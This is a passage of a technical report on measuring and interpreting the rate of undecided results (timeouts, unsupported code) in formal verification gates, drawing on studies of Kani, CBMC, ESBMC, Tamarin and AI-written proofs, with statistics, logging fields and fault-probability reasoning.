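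Tolmach and Klaus (2026), in *The proof is in the spec*, see the bottleneck moving to specifications and the choice of assumptions as proofs become easier to produce. The policy is easiest to adopt for properties such as memory safety, which one team can define once for every program, as the kernel's developers did for eBPF. For a rule such as "a refund never exceeds the original payment", somebody has to write the specification, and someone other than the code's author has to review it each time it changes.

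## How to measure the rate of undecided results

The drawbacks of all these policies grow as undecided results become more common, so a team that chooses one needs to know its undecided rate. This is the number of undecided results divided by the number of checks that should have run, for a stated unit of counting. The same log can give a rate of 2% or 9% depending on the unit, and the same set of programs can give 34% or 60% depending on which causes of undecided results the team counts.

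### Obligations, tasks and releases

Suppose 1% of obligations end undecided, and each result is independent of the others. The probability that a release with *n* obligations has no undecided results is then 0.99ⁿ. For 100 obligations that is about 37%, so about 63% of releases of that size contain at least one undecided result. A fail-closed gate would block most of these releases, even though its verifier settles 99% of obligations.

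Some real projects are about this size. *Kani* (2026), an evaluation of the Rust verifier, lists 34 harnesses for Firecracker, 102 for the network library s2n-quic and 153 for the time library Hifitime. If each harness independently had a 1% chance of ending undecided, 29% of Firecracker releases, 64% of s2n-quic releases and 79% of Hifitime releases would have at least one undecided result. To reduce that share to 5% among releases with 100 checks, the rate per check would have to fall to about 0.05%, or one in 2,000.

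The rate also depends on how the verifier groups assertions. When verification times out, Dafny by default reports only which definition timed out, but users can split the assertions into batches that succeed, fail or time out separately. If a method has 20 assertions and one is hard to prove, checking them all together produces one undecided result out of one, a rate of 100%. Separate checks might produce 19 proofs and one timeout, a rate of 5%, even though the code is the same and the hard assertion is still unproved.

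Easy checks also dilute the rate. If 5 of 100 checks are undecided and someone adds 900 trivial ones, the rate falls from 5% to 0.5%, although the same 5 checks are still undecided. This can happen without any intent to mislead, because tools now write harnesses automatically. In the campaign described in *Verifying the Rust Standard Library* (Cook, Delmas and colleagues, 2026), contributors wrote 725 Kani harnesses by hand over sixteen months, and a tool then generated 16,748. A team should therefore report the number of undecided results along with the rate, and the share of releases with at least one, since the gate passes or blocks releases.

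The share of releases with an undecided result has to be measured from the releases themselves, because undecided results are rarely independent. *MASTA* (Xiao, Deng and colleagues, 2026) provides data for comparing the rate per call with the rate per task. In its system, AI agents turn a written description of a security protocol into a formal model and check it with the Tamarin prover, with a limit of 300 seconds per call. Of 1,567 calls, 29 (1.85%) timed out, affecting 14 of the 149 modelling tasks (9.4%).

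The average task made 10.5 calls. If timeouts occurred independently, the chance of at least one in an average task would be 1 − (1 − 0.0185)^10.5, or about 18%, which would mean about 27 tasks instead of the observed 14. Differences in the number of calls per task lower the prediction and may explain some of the gap, but the timeouts probably also cluster. A model that is too hard for the prover tends to time out again when an agent reruns it. In one trace that Xiao and colleagues publish, two different checks of the same model consecutively reached the 300-second limit.

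The 1.85% is useful for planning computing capacity, and the 9.4% measures how often a timeout interrupted a piece of work. No task used up its one-hour budget, since the agents revised the models and tried again. All of these rates are probably lower than they would be on arbitrary protocols, because the benchmark includes only protocols whose original models Tamarin could verify within ten minutes.

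With 100 obligations per release and 1% of all obligations undecided, the share of releases with an undecided result could be anything from 1% to 100%. It is 1% if one release in a hundred has all its obligations undecided, and 100% if every release has exactly one. The second case is plausible, because a single difficult obligation that stays in the codebase can time out in every release.

### Which checks belong in the denominator

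The definition refers to all the checks that *should* have run. A log may have no entry for a check that never started, so the team needs a separate list of expected checks to count them.

Counting only the timeouts in a pipeline's log can miss proofs that developers have disabled. Developers of zerocopy, a Rust library for converting data in memory, disabled 12 proofs in their automatic pipeline because the proofs were too slow, so the log contains no timeouts for them. Kolyakov and colleagues counted these proofs as incomplete, which makes at least 12 of the project's 61 proof checks (20%) undecided.

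The Rust standard library shows how much the choice of denominator can matter. Its three main parts contain 33,955 functions. The harness generator skipped 17,207 of them and recorded a reason for each, most often that the function was generic (it works for many data types, and the tool could not choose one). It produced harnesses for the other 16,748. Kani verified 11,970 of these, and 4,778 failed.

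| What the team counts | Without a proof | Total | Rate |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Harnesses that the tool generated | 4,778 | 16,748 | 28.5% |
| All functions | 21,985 | 33,955 | 64.7% |
| All functions except Kani's own internal ones | 18,739 | 30,709 | 61.0% |

The last row is closest to the definition, because nobody expected a proof about Kani's internal functions. Cook and colleagues attribute the 4,778 failures to missing models, timeouts and unsupported features, without a count for each. They also describe harnesses that fail on inputs no well-behaved caller would supply, and the project labels these "needs contract". Some of the 4,778 may therefore be refutations of a property that was stated too broadly, rather than undecided results.

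Skipped checks can also be miscounted as passes. *VerifierBench* (Yin, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tests how well AI agents write programs that judge other agents' work. The researchers removed 35 tasks from the benchmark because the software that read the test results counted skipped tests as passes. In their own scoring, a timeout, a crash or a missing decision stays in the denominator and earns no credit. A gate's statistics can follow the same rule. However, a program that catches its own internal error and returns "fail" has still made a decision under this rule, so its crash looks like a refutation.

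An undecided rate can also rise because a verifier has become more accurate. *ESBMC-Arduino* (2026) describes a version of ESBMC for industrial controllers built on open hardware. The original tool allowed a sensor input to take any value that fits in a machine word, so it reported overflows that real 10-bit inputs can't cause. Adding the true range removed 54 false alarms, but ESBMC still could not prove those programs safe, so all 54 became undecided. A team that tracked only the undecided rate would mistake this improvement for a setback, so it should track refutations as well.

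### ESBMC on 8,918 C++ programs

Mahmud and colleagues publish enough detail about their mostly AI-written programs to work through these choices. ESBMC ran for up to 60 seconds on each program and followed each loop for at most ten iterations.

| ESBMC's verdict | Programs | Share |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Failed (a violation with a counterexample) | 2,058 | 23.1% |
| Success (no violation within the bound) | 1,501 | 16.8% |
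| Timeout | 3,036 | 34.0% |
| Parse error | 2,315 | 26.0% |
| Other error | 8 | 0.1% |

Only 3,559 programs (39.9%) got a decision, so the undecided rate is 60.1%. Counting only timeouts would give a rate of 34.0%, or 46.0% if the programs that ESBMC could not parse were first removed from the total.

The undecided programs also make the overall failure rate uncertain. Among decided programs, the failure rate is 2,058 ÷ 3,559, or 57.8%. This is a fair estimate for all 8,918 programs only if the undecided ones would fail equally often, which ESBMC's results can't establish. Without that assumption, the overall rate could be anywhere from 23.1% to 83.2%. The low end, 2,058 ÷ 8,918, assumes that none of the undecided programs would fail, and the high end, (2,058 + 5,359) ÷ 8,918, assumes that all of them would.

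For any gate, if *f* of *n* checks are refuted and *u* are undecided, the share of obligations that are false lies between *f*/*n* and (*f* + *u*)/*n*. The distance between these worst-case bounds is the undecided rate, *u*/*n*. An undecided rate of 2% therefore narrows the share of false obligations to a range of 2 percentage points, while a rate of 60% leaves a range of 60 points.

The 83.2% upper bound covers only violations within ten iterations. Mahmud and colleagues give the example of a program that repeatedly subtracts a divisor from a number and counts the steps. For large inputs, the loop runs more than 2³¹ times and the counter overflows, but ESBMC reported success because it checked only ten iterations. Some of the 1,501 successes may be full proofs, but the run did not use unwinding assertions, so its results don't show which. A strict count for the full obligation would treat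 all 1,501 as undecided, which would raise the undecided rate to 76.9% and the upper bound on failures to 100%.

The failures also need careful interpretation, because ESBMC allowed a program's input to be any value, including values that the programming task rules out. A counterexample therefore shows that the program fails a stricter obligation than the one the programmer was trying to meet.

### How three small edits changed the result

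ESBMC decided only 21.7% of the programs as originally written and failed to parse 5,039, mostly because of the catch-all header mentioned earlier. Without changing what the programs do, Mahmud and colleagues replaced the header with ordinary ones, removed two calls that speed up input and output, and added braces around the bodies of certain loops. The table gives the share of programs ESBMC decided at each stage.

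| Who wrote the programs | Programs | As written | After the header edit | After all three edits |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gemma 3 | 2,238 | 33.3% | 33.3% | 33.3% |
| LLaMA 3.3 | 2,496 | 26.4% | 29.6% | 38.8% |
| Qwen 2.5 Coder | 2,489 | 16.5% | 21.5% | 34.1% |
| People | 1,695 | 7.1% | 46.9% | 58.9% |
| All | 8,918 | 21.7% | 31.5% | 39.9% |

Human programmers used the header in 84.1% of their programs, and Gemma never used it. Before the edits, ESBMC decided about 25% of the AI-written programs and 7% of the human ones. After the edits, it decided 35% of the AI-written programs and 59% of the human ones. The low rate for human programs before the edits was therefore mostly due to a habit from programming contests, rather than to people writing code that is harder to verify. The rates after the edits may still reflect other habits, since ESBMC could not parse about a quarter of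 the edited programs.

The edits also increased the number of timeouts. The number of programs that timed out or ended in some other error rose from roughly 1,900 to about 3,000. Many of the programs that ESBMC could now read were too hard for it to settle in a minute. A team that tracked only timeouts would have concluded that these useful edits had made things worse.

Too many programs were undecided to tell from ESBMC's results whether AI-written or human code violates the checked properties more often. Among decided programs, 56.9% of the AI-written ones and 60.1% of the human ones failed. The worst-case bounds on the failure rate are 20.2% to 84.7% for AI-written programs and 35.4% to 76.5% for human ones, so the human range lies inside the AI range. Mahmud and colleagues also treat this comparison as descriptive. The AI-written programs came from older open-weight models, so the figures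 are weak evidence about code from current AI systems.

### Whether a second run gives the same number

When Mahmud and colleagues ran the same configuration twice, the results differed on 537 programs (6% of the total). They attribute this to machine load, because a busy computer gets less of the search done in 60 seconds. The overall rate of undecided results may have changed by much less than 6%, since some programs probably became undecided while others became decided. Even if the overall rate is stable, an author's change can pass on Monday and time out on Tuesday.

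A limit on solver steps removes most of this variation, because many solvers count their work in units that do not depend on the speed of the machine. DARUM, a tool for finding unstable Dafny proofs, uses Z3's resource units, and its documentation calls "out of resources" a more precise equivalent of a timeout. GNATprove reports a number of steps that was enough for every proof in a run. According to AdaCore's *How to View GNATprove Output*, a user who sets that number as the limit and switches off the time and memory limits will get all the same proofs again.

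A step limit doesn't guarantee that a check will finish within a given time, so a gate also needs a time limit, set high enough that checks on healthy machines rarely reach it. The log should record checks that reach the time limit separately from those that reach the step limit, because the likely cause is a slow machine or a stalled process.

Fixed steps and a fixed seed make a result repeatable, but it may still depend on how the formula happens to be written, because solvers can respond very differently to equivalent versions. To measure this, researchers give the solver many equivalent versions of each query. In *Quantifying SMT Solver Instability for Formal Verification*, Evans, Hansen and Shorter (2026) shuffled the order of the assertions and recorded each query's success rate, the share of versions that finished within the time limit. When some versions time out, they call the query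 unsolvable if fewer than 5% finish, stable if more than 95% finish, and unstable if a statistical test supports a success rate between those values. When every version finishes, they call the query unstable if the standard deviation of its run times is at least as large as their mean, with 95% confidence.

*A Deeper Look at Depth* (2026) took 60 queries, chosen partly for their instability, and made 99 altered versions of each. With the standard solver and a 60-second limit, the outcome for 27 of the queries changed from version to version. A gate that ran each query once would have recorded one verdict for each of the 27, with no sign that a trivial edit could change it.

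A few runs can miss a rare success. In the walkthrough for DARUM, the developer verified one Dafny method 300 times with a small resource limit, and only one run succeeded. At that rate, ten runs would have about a 3% chance of including a success. Runs also need different seeds, because Dafny uses seed 0 by default and rerunning it unchanged mostly repeats the same search.

Retries lower the undecided rate that a gate records, because a check needs only one successful attempt to pass. If a check succeeds in 60% of runs, it stays undecided 40% of the time in a gate that tries once, but only 6.4% of the time in a gate that tries three independent seeds. Anyone comparing two teams' undecided rates therefore needs to know how many attempts each gate makes. A team can also rerun a sample of its checks overnight with, say, ten seeds each, and count how many the verifier settles every time, sometimes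 and never.

Rates from different tool versions aren't directly comparable. Dafny's *What is brittleness?* (2023) describes a function on rational numbers that version 3.13.1 verifies without much difficulty and version 4 cannot verify. Settings also affect the rate. When Mahmud and colleagues raised the loop bound to 20 iterations and the timeout from 60 to 120 seconds, ESBMC decided 16.8% of the unedited programs instead of 21.7%, because the extra time did not make up for the larger formulas.

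### How sure a small sample can be

A team that has just installed a verifier may have only a few dozen results. Suppose 3 of its first 60 checks are undecided. The observed rate is 5%, but another 60 checks from the same codebase could easily include as few as one undecided result or as many as seven.

The simplest 95% confidence interval, *p* ± 1.96√(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*), runs from −0.5% to 10.5% here, and a negative rate is impossible. The Wilson interval works better for small samples and rare events:

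(*p* + *z*²/2*n* ± *z*√(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n* + *z*²/4*n*²)) ÷ (1 + *z*²/*n*), with *z* = 1.96.

If 3 of 60 proof checks are undecided, the 95% Wilson interval for the undecided rate is 1.7% to 13.7%. A release with 100 independent proof obligations would have about an 82% chance of at least one undecided result at the lower rate, and would be almost certain to have one at the higher rate. The team therefore knows that a strict fail-closed policy, which blocks a release on any undecided result, would stop most of its releases, even though it knows the rate only roughly.

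If none of the first 50 checks is undecided, the true rate could still be as high as about 6%, because at that rate 50 checks in a row would all be decided about one time in twenty. A common shortcut for estimating this upper limit is to divide 3 by the number of checks.

These formulas assume independent results, so their intervals are too narrow when results are clustered. The Wilson interval for the 1,567 Tamarin calls is 1.3% to 2.6%, but the calls belong to 149 tasks, which are variants of only 10 protocols. Adding another difficult protocol to the benchmark could have changed the rate substantially, so the real uncertainty is wider than the interval suggests.

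One remedy is to resample whole groups. The team draws protocols (or, for a gate, code changes) at random from its own data, with replacement, until it has as many as it started with. It computes the undecided rate, repeats this a few thousand times, and uses the middle 95% of the results as the interval. This is a version of the bootstrap, which Evans and colleagues use on individual run times. Even this method is rough with only ten groups. No interval corrects for a biased selection, such as leaving out protocols that take more than ten minutes.

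### Why a timeout is not a run time

Teams often want to know how long checks take so that they can choose a time budget. If a check times out at 60 seconds, the team knows only that 60 seconds is a lower limit on its run time. The check might have finished a second later, a week later or never. Statisticians call such a run time censored.

Suppose eight of ten checks finish in 5 seconds each and two reach a 60-second limit. If the team drops the timeouts, the average is 5 seconds, which makes the verifier look fast because it excludes the hard cases the verifier failed to finish. If the team enters 60 seconds for each timeout, the average is 16 seconds. Some researchers enter twice the limit as a penalty, which gives 28 seconds. Evans and colleagues object to the penalty because nobody knows how far it is from the true run time. The choice of method changes the average more than fivefold,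 and none of the three figures is the true average run time.

The same problem can affect published averages. Evans and colleagues report a mean of 1,114 seconds for cvc5 on hard queries from bounded model checking, with a limit of 1,200 seconds. Only 9% of the runs finished, so the mean appears to consist mostly of runs counted at the limit. They avoid drawing conclusions from such cases and calculate variation in run time only for queries where every version finished.

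The median is safer. In the example with ten checks, it is 5 seconds no matter how long the two timed-out checks would have taken. A team can report any percentile of running time up to the share of checks that finished. Here it can say that 80% finished within 5 seconds, but it can't give a time for 90%.

The same data also give the undecided rate under a smaller budget. Of the checks that completed in the study by Kolyakov and colleagues, 64% finished within one second and 87% within ten. Counting those that did not complete, a one-second limit would have left nearly 40% of the 2,005 checks undecided, and a ten-second limit about one in six. The main budget of 15 minutes and 6 gigabytes of memory left 5.4% undecided. Results from 15-minute runs can't predict the rate under a larger budget, so Kolyakov and colleagues ran the remaining checks again with an extended budget, which reduced the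 rate to 2.8%.

The Kaplan–Meier estimator, a method from medical statistics, can combine checks with different time limits into one curve. It assumes that a check's time limit is unrelated to how long the check would have taken without one. A team that gives its hardest code the longest limits breaks this assumption and should draw a separate curve for each limit.

### What to record for each check

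On each run, the pipeline for the Rust standard library writes a report that is a useful model for a log. The report has an entry for every function, stating whether a harness exists, whether it succeeded and which tool ran it. A function with no harness still has an entry, so it stays in the denominator. To calculate an undecided rate, a team also needs the reason for each failure.

The log should record the verdict and the reason for it in separate fields. In the trace from Xiao and colleagues, the two timed-out checks are labeled "falsified, timeout", so a script that searched for "falsified" would count both as refutations. The log should also state which limit the check reached. Certora distinguishes a single solver run that reaches its own limit from a hard stop, and a team that treats these as the same may raise the wrong limit.

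Yin and colleagues link every recorded decision to the exact contents of the test case and the version of the verifier that produced it. A proof gate also needs to link each result to the exact code and specification, because a proof of an earlier version doesn't show that the current one is correct. The following fields are about the minimum.

| Field | Example | Mistake it prevents |
| --- | --- | --- |
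| Obligation | parse_header, array bounds | Mixing functions, harnesses and single assertions in one rate |
| Release and versions of code and specification | Release 41, commit 4f2a91c, specification 12 | Counting an old proof, or a proof of a weaker property |
| Verdict | Undecided | Treating everything except a refutation as a pass |
| Cause and limit reached | Timeout, solver steps | Raising a budget when the parser is at fault |
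| Budget and amount used | 5 million steps, all used, 48 seconds | Treating a censored run time as a complete one |
| Bound | 10 iterations, unwinding assertions off | Recording a bounded proof as a full one |
| Tools and settings | Verifier and solver versions, all options | Blaming the code for the effects of an upgrade |
| Attempt and seed | Attempt 2 of 3, seed 7 | Counting one obligation three times |

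The gate should create these entries from the list of expected checks before any verifier starts, with "undecided" as the verdict and "not run" as the cause. Each check then overwrites its entry when it finishes. If a machine crashes or someone disables a proof, the original entry stays in the log and counts towards the undecided rate.

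## How often checks end undecided, and why

A team can block undecided code without much trouble if few of its checks end undecided, but blocking is hardly practical if half do. Published rates of undecided results range from under 3% to 74%. The low rates come from proof checks that projects maintain alongside their code, and the high ones mostly from code that nobody adapted to a verifier.

### Proof checks that projects maintain

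Kolyakov and colleagues collected 2,005 proof checks that use either Kani, a bounded model checker for Rust, or CBMC, a similar tool for C. The table splits the results by tool, first on the main budget of 15 minutes and 6 gigabytes and then on a larger budget whose size the researchers don't state.

| | CBMC | Kani | Both |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Proof checks | 1,320 | 685 | 2,005 |
| Undecided on the main budget | 39 (3.0%) | 70 (10.2%) | 109 (5.4%) |
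| Settled by the larger budget | 24 | 28 | 52 |
| Still undecided | 15 (1.1%) | 42 (6.1%) | 57 (2.8%) |
| – out of time | 1 | 24 | 25 |
| – out of memory | 12 | 17 | 29 |
| – other causes | 2 | 1 | 3 |

More time or memory settled about half of the undecided cases. The extended runs took 18.6 machine hours, or about 21 minutes for each extra proof, while the median check that finished took 0.6 seconds. Two of the finished CBMC checks failed an unwinding assertion, so under a strict count they would also be undecided.

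Much of the gap between the tools comes from two projects. The payment network xln had 12 timeouts among its 28 checks, and zerocopy had the 12 proofs that its developers had disabled as too slow. Together these would account for all 24 of Kani's timeouts. Without the two projects, at most 18 of Kani's remaining 596 checks (3%) stayed undecided. Kani also needs more memory, with a median peak of 376 megabytes compared with 80 for CBMC. How developers write the checks may matter too. About 45% of the CBMC checks use simpler stand-ins for some of the functions that the code calls, but only 5% of the Kani checks do.

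The amount of code in a check does not reliably predict how long the check takes. A curve fitted by Kolyakov and colleagues predicts about one second for a CBMC check of 100 lines and 16 seconds for one of 1,000, but the running times of checks covering similar amounts of code differed by a factor of up to 10,000. Running time seems to depend more on what the code does. Of the 57 checks that never finished, 22 involved features such as loops or recursion without a fixed limit, or buffers that could have any size.

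These low rates describe checks that somebody had already made to work. None of the 2,005 checks found a violation of its property, which suggests that developers had fixed the code or the check before saving it. Developers will probably narrow, disable or delete a check that always times out. Among the checks that set a loop bound, the median largest bound is only two. The checks also cover a small part of the larger projects, with between 1 and 264 functions checked per project, while some projects contain thousands. The Tamarin timeouts in *MASTA* (1.85% of calls) come from a similarly selected set.

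### Code that nobody prepared for proof

Wang, Farrell and colleagues (2025), in *Supporting Software Formal Verification with Large Language Models*, used ten aerospace control problems from Lockheed Martin. They could generate C code for nine of them, which had 58 written requirements in total. They first compiled results from existing verifiers, which had proved 12 requirements, refuted 17 and left 29 undetermined. The paper gives the undetermined share as 39%, but 29 of 58 is 50%.

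They then tested their own system, SpecVerify, which uses Claude 3.5 Sonnet to turn each requirement into assertions and ESBMC to check them. It completed checks for 27 of the 58 requirements and left 31 (53%) unfinished, mostly because the solver timed out. CoCoSim, a NASA tool that needs more manual work, also completed 27.

| System | Lines of C | Requirements | Completed by SpecVerify |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
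| Autopilot state machine | 219 | 13 | 13 |
| Control loop regulators | 134 | 10 | 5 |
| Signal integrator | 41 | 5 | 4 |
| Triple-sensor monitor | 122 | 4 | 3 |
| Airspeed monitor | 43 | 2 | 1 |
| Guidance algorithm | 114 | 7 | 1 |
| Coordinate rotation | 82 | 8 | 0 |
| Control allocator | 187 | 5 | 0 |
| Neural network | 251 | 4 | 0 |

All nine programs are short, and length explains little here either. SpecVerify left no requirements unfinished for the 219-line state machine, but left all of them unfinished for the 82-line coordinate rotation. The state machine mostly switches between modes, whereas the last four systems in the table compute with sines, square roots, matrices or neural network layers. Those four account for 23 of the 31 unfinished requirements. The state machine's perfect score somewhat overstates performance, because it was the training example for every tool. Without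 it, SpecVerify left 31 of 45 requirements unfinished (69%).

In *Décalage*, a separate study from *The Illusion of Safety*, Mahmud, Tasnim and colleagues (2026) had four small open models write C++ from public requirements documents. The models have between 1.5 and 3 billion parameters, so they are much weaker than the systems most companies would use. ESBMC then checked the code one function at a time, with a limit of 30 seconds and eight iterations of each loop. It ran only on sections of code that compiled and had no empty or placeholder functions.

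| ESBMC's verdict | First version | After two rounds of repair |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Verified within the bound | 89 | 182 |
| Violation | 123 | 224 |
| Timeout | 6 | 43 |
| Unsupported code | 75 | 152 |
| Functions checked | 293 | 601 |
| Undecided rate | 27.6% | 32.4% |

The undecided rate is much lower than the 60% in *The Illusion of Safety* only because 179 violations that nobody inspected individually are counted as decided. These violations, out of 224 after repair, are in the simplified models that ESBMC uses in place of the C++ standard library, not in the generated code. If a gate treated them as undecided until someone inspected each one, its undecided rate would be 62%.

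The choice of denominator affects the undecided rate even more. The four models wrote 5,145 functions in the first round, and ESBMC reached a verdict on 212 of them. If every function should have been checked, the undecided rate is 96%. But most of those functions were in files that did not compile, and an ordinary build would have stopped them before any proof check.

Unsupported code caused far more undecided results than timeouts did. In a sample of 60 unsupported functions, 40 failed first because ESBMC's library model could not match an ordinary text operation, such as searching a string or inserting text into it. Timeouts became more common after repair, with about 12% of the roughly 300 added functions timing out, compared with 2% of the original 293. The repairs had replaced many empty functions with real code, which may have given the solver more to do.

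### Undecided results in under a second

A verifier can also give up long before its time limit. *ESBMC-Arduino* checks industrial control programs for arithmetic overflow. These programs run in an endless cycle of scans: each scan reads the sensors, computes and sets the outputs. Unrolling a fixed number of scans can't cover an endless run, so the tool uses k-induction, which has two parts:

1. The base case checks the first *k* scans.
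2. The inductive step starts from an arbitrary state, assumes that the property has held for *k* scans in a row, and tries to prove that it holds in the next one.

If both parts succeed, the property holds forever. But the inductive step can fail for a true property. Suppose a counter starts at 0, goes up by 2 in each scan, and returns to 0 after it reaches 10, so it can never equal 11. The inductive step may still start with the counter at 9, which no real run produces, and one scan later the counter is at 11. Raising *k* to 2 doesn't help, because the counter could have gone from 7 to 9 to 11, and every larger *k* has an odd starting value that also leads to 11. Once someone adds the fact that the counter is always even, the proof succeeds at once.

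When the tool allowed any sensor value, checks on 37 of 123 control programs written by third parties ended undecided. When it limited readings to the sensors' real range, the number rose to 91 (74%), because the 54 false alarms described earlier also became undecided. Every run finished in under a second, so a gate would have recorded the same 91 undecided results with a one-second limit as with a one-hour limit. In a case the researchers traced, the inductive step failed because it had to allow any value for data that a component keeps from one loop iteration to the next, much as with the counter.

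The researchers also generated C code from the relevant parts of the 54 programs and ran CBMC on it with the same limits on sensor readings. CBMC found no overflow in any of them. This result is weaker than the proof ESBMC had attempted, because it covers only a bounded run rather than all future scans.

### When AI agents write the proofs

An AI prover can supply the kind of missing fact that stops an automatic verifier, such as that the counter is even. In *TLA-Verus*, Strelbytska, Mészáros and colleagues (2026) tested this on descriptions of distributed systems written in TLA+, a modelling language that companies such as Amazon and MongoDB use. They translated the descriptions into Verus, a Rust verifier that relies on an SMT solver, and had an agent running Anthropic's Opus write the proofs.

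In one test the agent proved 492 of 500 properties and ran out of budget on the other 8 (1.6%). This was another selected set, because the researchers had drawn all 500 from properties that the agent had already proved in a different translation. In the larger run behind this test, the agent proved 3,094 of 5,160 properties and left 40% without a proof. Some of those unproved properties are false as stated and others are true but hard to prove, and Strelbytska and colleagues acknowledge that their system can't reliably distinguish the two. In one case the agent claimed that a property was unprovable, a second AI agent reviewed and rejected the claim, and the first agent then found a proof.

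Translation caused a bigger loss than proof search. The researchers' translation program could not handle 10,389 of the 16,459 system-property pairs they started with. An AI translator produced usable versions of 12,352 pairs, but it also labelled 2,851 unprovable, and a gate could not treat that label as a refutation.

The solver's limits don't seem to have been the main obstacle in the 492 successful cases. On average, Verus returned "failed verification" about 0.3 times per proof, and an error in a name or a trigger about 1.5 times. A trigger is an annotation that controls when the solver applies a statement about all values, and Verus rejects a proof if it can't use the trigger. An agent can correct such mistakes from the error message. The counts cover only finished proofs, so they don't show why the other attempts failed.

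### Proofs that break after a harmless edit

In all these studies, a check that finished might time out or return "unknown" after an edit that doesn't change the program's meaning, or after an update to the solver or verifier. This is called proof instability. *Towards SMT Solver Stability via Input Normalization* (2024) explains how an edit can cause it. If a developer moves or renames a function, the verifier may generate its formula with the declarations in a different order or under different names. The new formula means the same as the old one, but the solver may no longer find a proof.

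Zhou, Bosamiya and colleagues measured the problem in *Mariposa* (2023). They took 17,043 solver queries from six existing projects in three verification frameworks and ran equivalent variants of each, for example with variables renamed or assertions reordered, on several solver versions. This took more than three million queries, roughly 180 for each original, and about 578 days of processor time. The solvers are now at least three years old, so the study is more useful for its method than for the rates it reports.

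A verifier usually gives the solver many facts about the program, most of them irrelevant to the property being checked. In a later paper, *Context Pruning for More Robust SMT-based Program Verification*, Zhou and colleagues attribute 78% of the instability in existing sets of queries to the irrelevant ones, which their tool SHAKE filters out. *Cazamariposas*, by an overlapping team, diagnoses and repairs individual proofs after they break. Input normalization rewrites equivalent formulas into a common form, so that renaming a function affects the solver less.

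Cebeci, Bjørner and colleagues argue in *A Conjecture Regarding SMT Instability* (2025) that most instability comes from engineering faults that solver developers could fix. They examined 11 unstable queries by hand. Bugs in Z3 caused six, unsuitable settings caused two, and the other three came from triggers that followed the solver's rules but not the user's expectations. For three of the queries affected by bugs, every variant timed out at 60 seconds, which would have suggested that the properties were too hard, but Z3 solved each query in under a second after the repair.

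The two explanations are compatible, because extra facts give a solver more chances to hit a bug or a poor setting. But 11 queries are too few to support a general claim, especially since Cebeci and colleagues chose ones that had puzzled them or that other people had reported. Each query also took several days to investigate, after months of training, so few teams could study their own timeouts that way.

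None of the undecided rates in this section distinguishes checks that always fail to finish from checks that would finish with a new random seed or a renamed variable.

### What the code, property, harness and budget contribute

The undecided rate is 2.8% for maintained proof checks and 50% or more elsewhere. The studies differ in code, properties, harnesses, tools and budgets, so the gap can't be attributed to any one cause. Comparisons within a single study are more informative because they change one factor and keep most of the others fixed.

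| What changed | What stayed the same | Undecided or unsolved | Source |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Code: three small edits | What the programs do, verifier, budget | 78% → 60% | *The Illusion of Safety* |
| Property: "never happens" → "eventually happens" | AI provers, attempts allowed, average length | 31% → 47% | Strelbytska and colleagues |
| Harness: any sensor value → real range | Programs, verifier | 30% → 74% | *ESBMC-Arduino* |
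| Harness: assertions by Claude → by ChatGPT | Code, requirements, verifier | 53% → 74% | Wang and colleagues |
| Budget: main → larger | Checks, tools | 5.4% → 2.8% | Kolyakov and colleagues |
| Prover: strongest → weakest AI model | 40 tasks, attempts allowed | 0% → 100% | Strelbytska and colleagues |

Particular constructs in the code, such as trigonometry, unbounded loops or an unsupported header, affect whether a check ends undecided much more than the code's length does. Authors can sometimes replace such a construct without redesigning the program, but a controller that has to compute a rotation can't avoid trigonometry.

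Some properties can be harder to verify than others, even for the same kind of system. Strelbytska and colleagues gave 11 AI models ten tasks that required proving that something bad never happens and ten that required proving that something good eventually happens. The models left 34 of 110 attempts unsolved on the first kind and 52 of 110 on the second. The second kind of proof has to show that the system keeps making progress, which usually requires an argument about which steps it must eventually take.

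Either a poor harness or a more realistic one can raise the rate of undecided checks. In the study by Wang and colleagues, ChatGPT produced no usable assertion for 23 of the 58 requirements, so the verifier had nothing to check. In *ESBMC-Arduino*, the rate rose because a more realistic harness removed false alarms. A harness can also lower the rate by checking less. Kolyakov and colleagues found 124 checks that covered less than half of the code they could reach, and about half of these used fixed inputs or configurations that left other paths unexplored.

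The two AI models in the last row show how much the prover matters. Claude Opus 5 solved all 40 tasks, averaging 1.1 attempts on one version of them. The open model gpt-oss-120b used all ten attempts every time and solved none, and more attempts would probably have helped little.

A longer time limit can help only when the check was still running at the original limit. That was true of nearly all the 109 undecided checks in the maintained projects, and the longer limit settled about half of them. In *Décalage*, only 43 of the 195 functions still undecided after repair had timed out, so more time could have settled at most 22% of them. More time could not have settled any of the 91 undecided control programs.

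## Whether undecided code is more often faulty, and what each policy costs

Blocking undecided code is expensive when the undecided rate is high, but the danger of shipping it depends on how much of it is faulty. To choose a policy, a team has to estimate that share and the rough cost of a shipped fault, a delayed release and a review.

### From an undecided result to the chance of a fault

Suppose 1% of changes break the property that the verifier checks, and checks end undecided for 10% of faulty changes and 5% of sound ones. Out of 100,000 changes, 1,000 are faulty and 99,000 are sound. Checks end undecided for 100 of the faulty changes and 4,950 of the sound ones, so about 2% of the 5,050 undecided changes are faulty.

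Bayes' rule gives the same answer directly. With F for faulty, S for sound and U for undecided,

P(F | U) / P(S | U) = P(F) / P(S) × P(U | F) / P(U | S) = 1/99 × 10%/5% = 2/99.

The second factor, the likelihood ratio, is 2 here, so an undecided result doubles the odds of a fault. But faults were rare before the check, so 98% of the undecided changes are still sound. Even with a ratio of 10, 91% of them would be sound.

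A correct verifier never proves a faulty change, so undecided changes are always at least as risky as proved ones. Whether they are riskier than the average change depends on the ratio. With a ratio of 1, they would be faulty as often as the average change, which is still riskier than proved changes.

The ratio could plausibly be above or below 1. Faulty code can be quicker to decide, because the solver may stop at the first counterexample but must rule out every possible one for sound code. This lowers the ratio. But complicated code is probably more prone to both mistakes and timeouts, and tests remove the faults that common inputs trigger, leaving the verifier with those that are hard to find. Both effects raise the ratio.

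### What later checks found in undecided cases

There is little direct evidence on whether undecided code is more often faulty than decided code. To compare the two fault rates, someone has to use a method other than the proof check to find out which cases in each group were faulty.

*Model-Based Testing of an Intermediate Verifier Using Executable Operational Semantics* (2025) comes closest to testing whether undecided code is more often faulty, though not with ordinary software. The study generated about a million well-typed random programs for Boogie, the verifier that Dafny builds on, and ran each one under a precise definition of the language, which established what almost all of them do. Boogie timed out on 26. Of these, 11 fail when run, and 15 loop forever, which counts as correct because Boogie only checks that a program doesn't fail. Failing programs timed out only about a third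 as often as the others. If both kinds had timed out equally often, about 17 of the 26 would have been failing programs.

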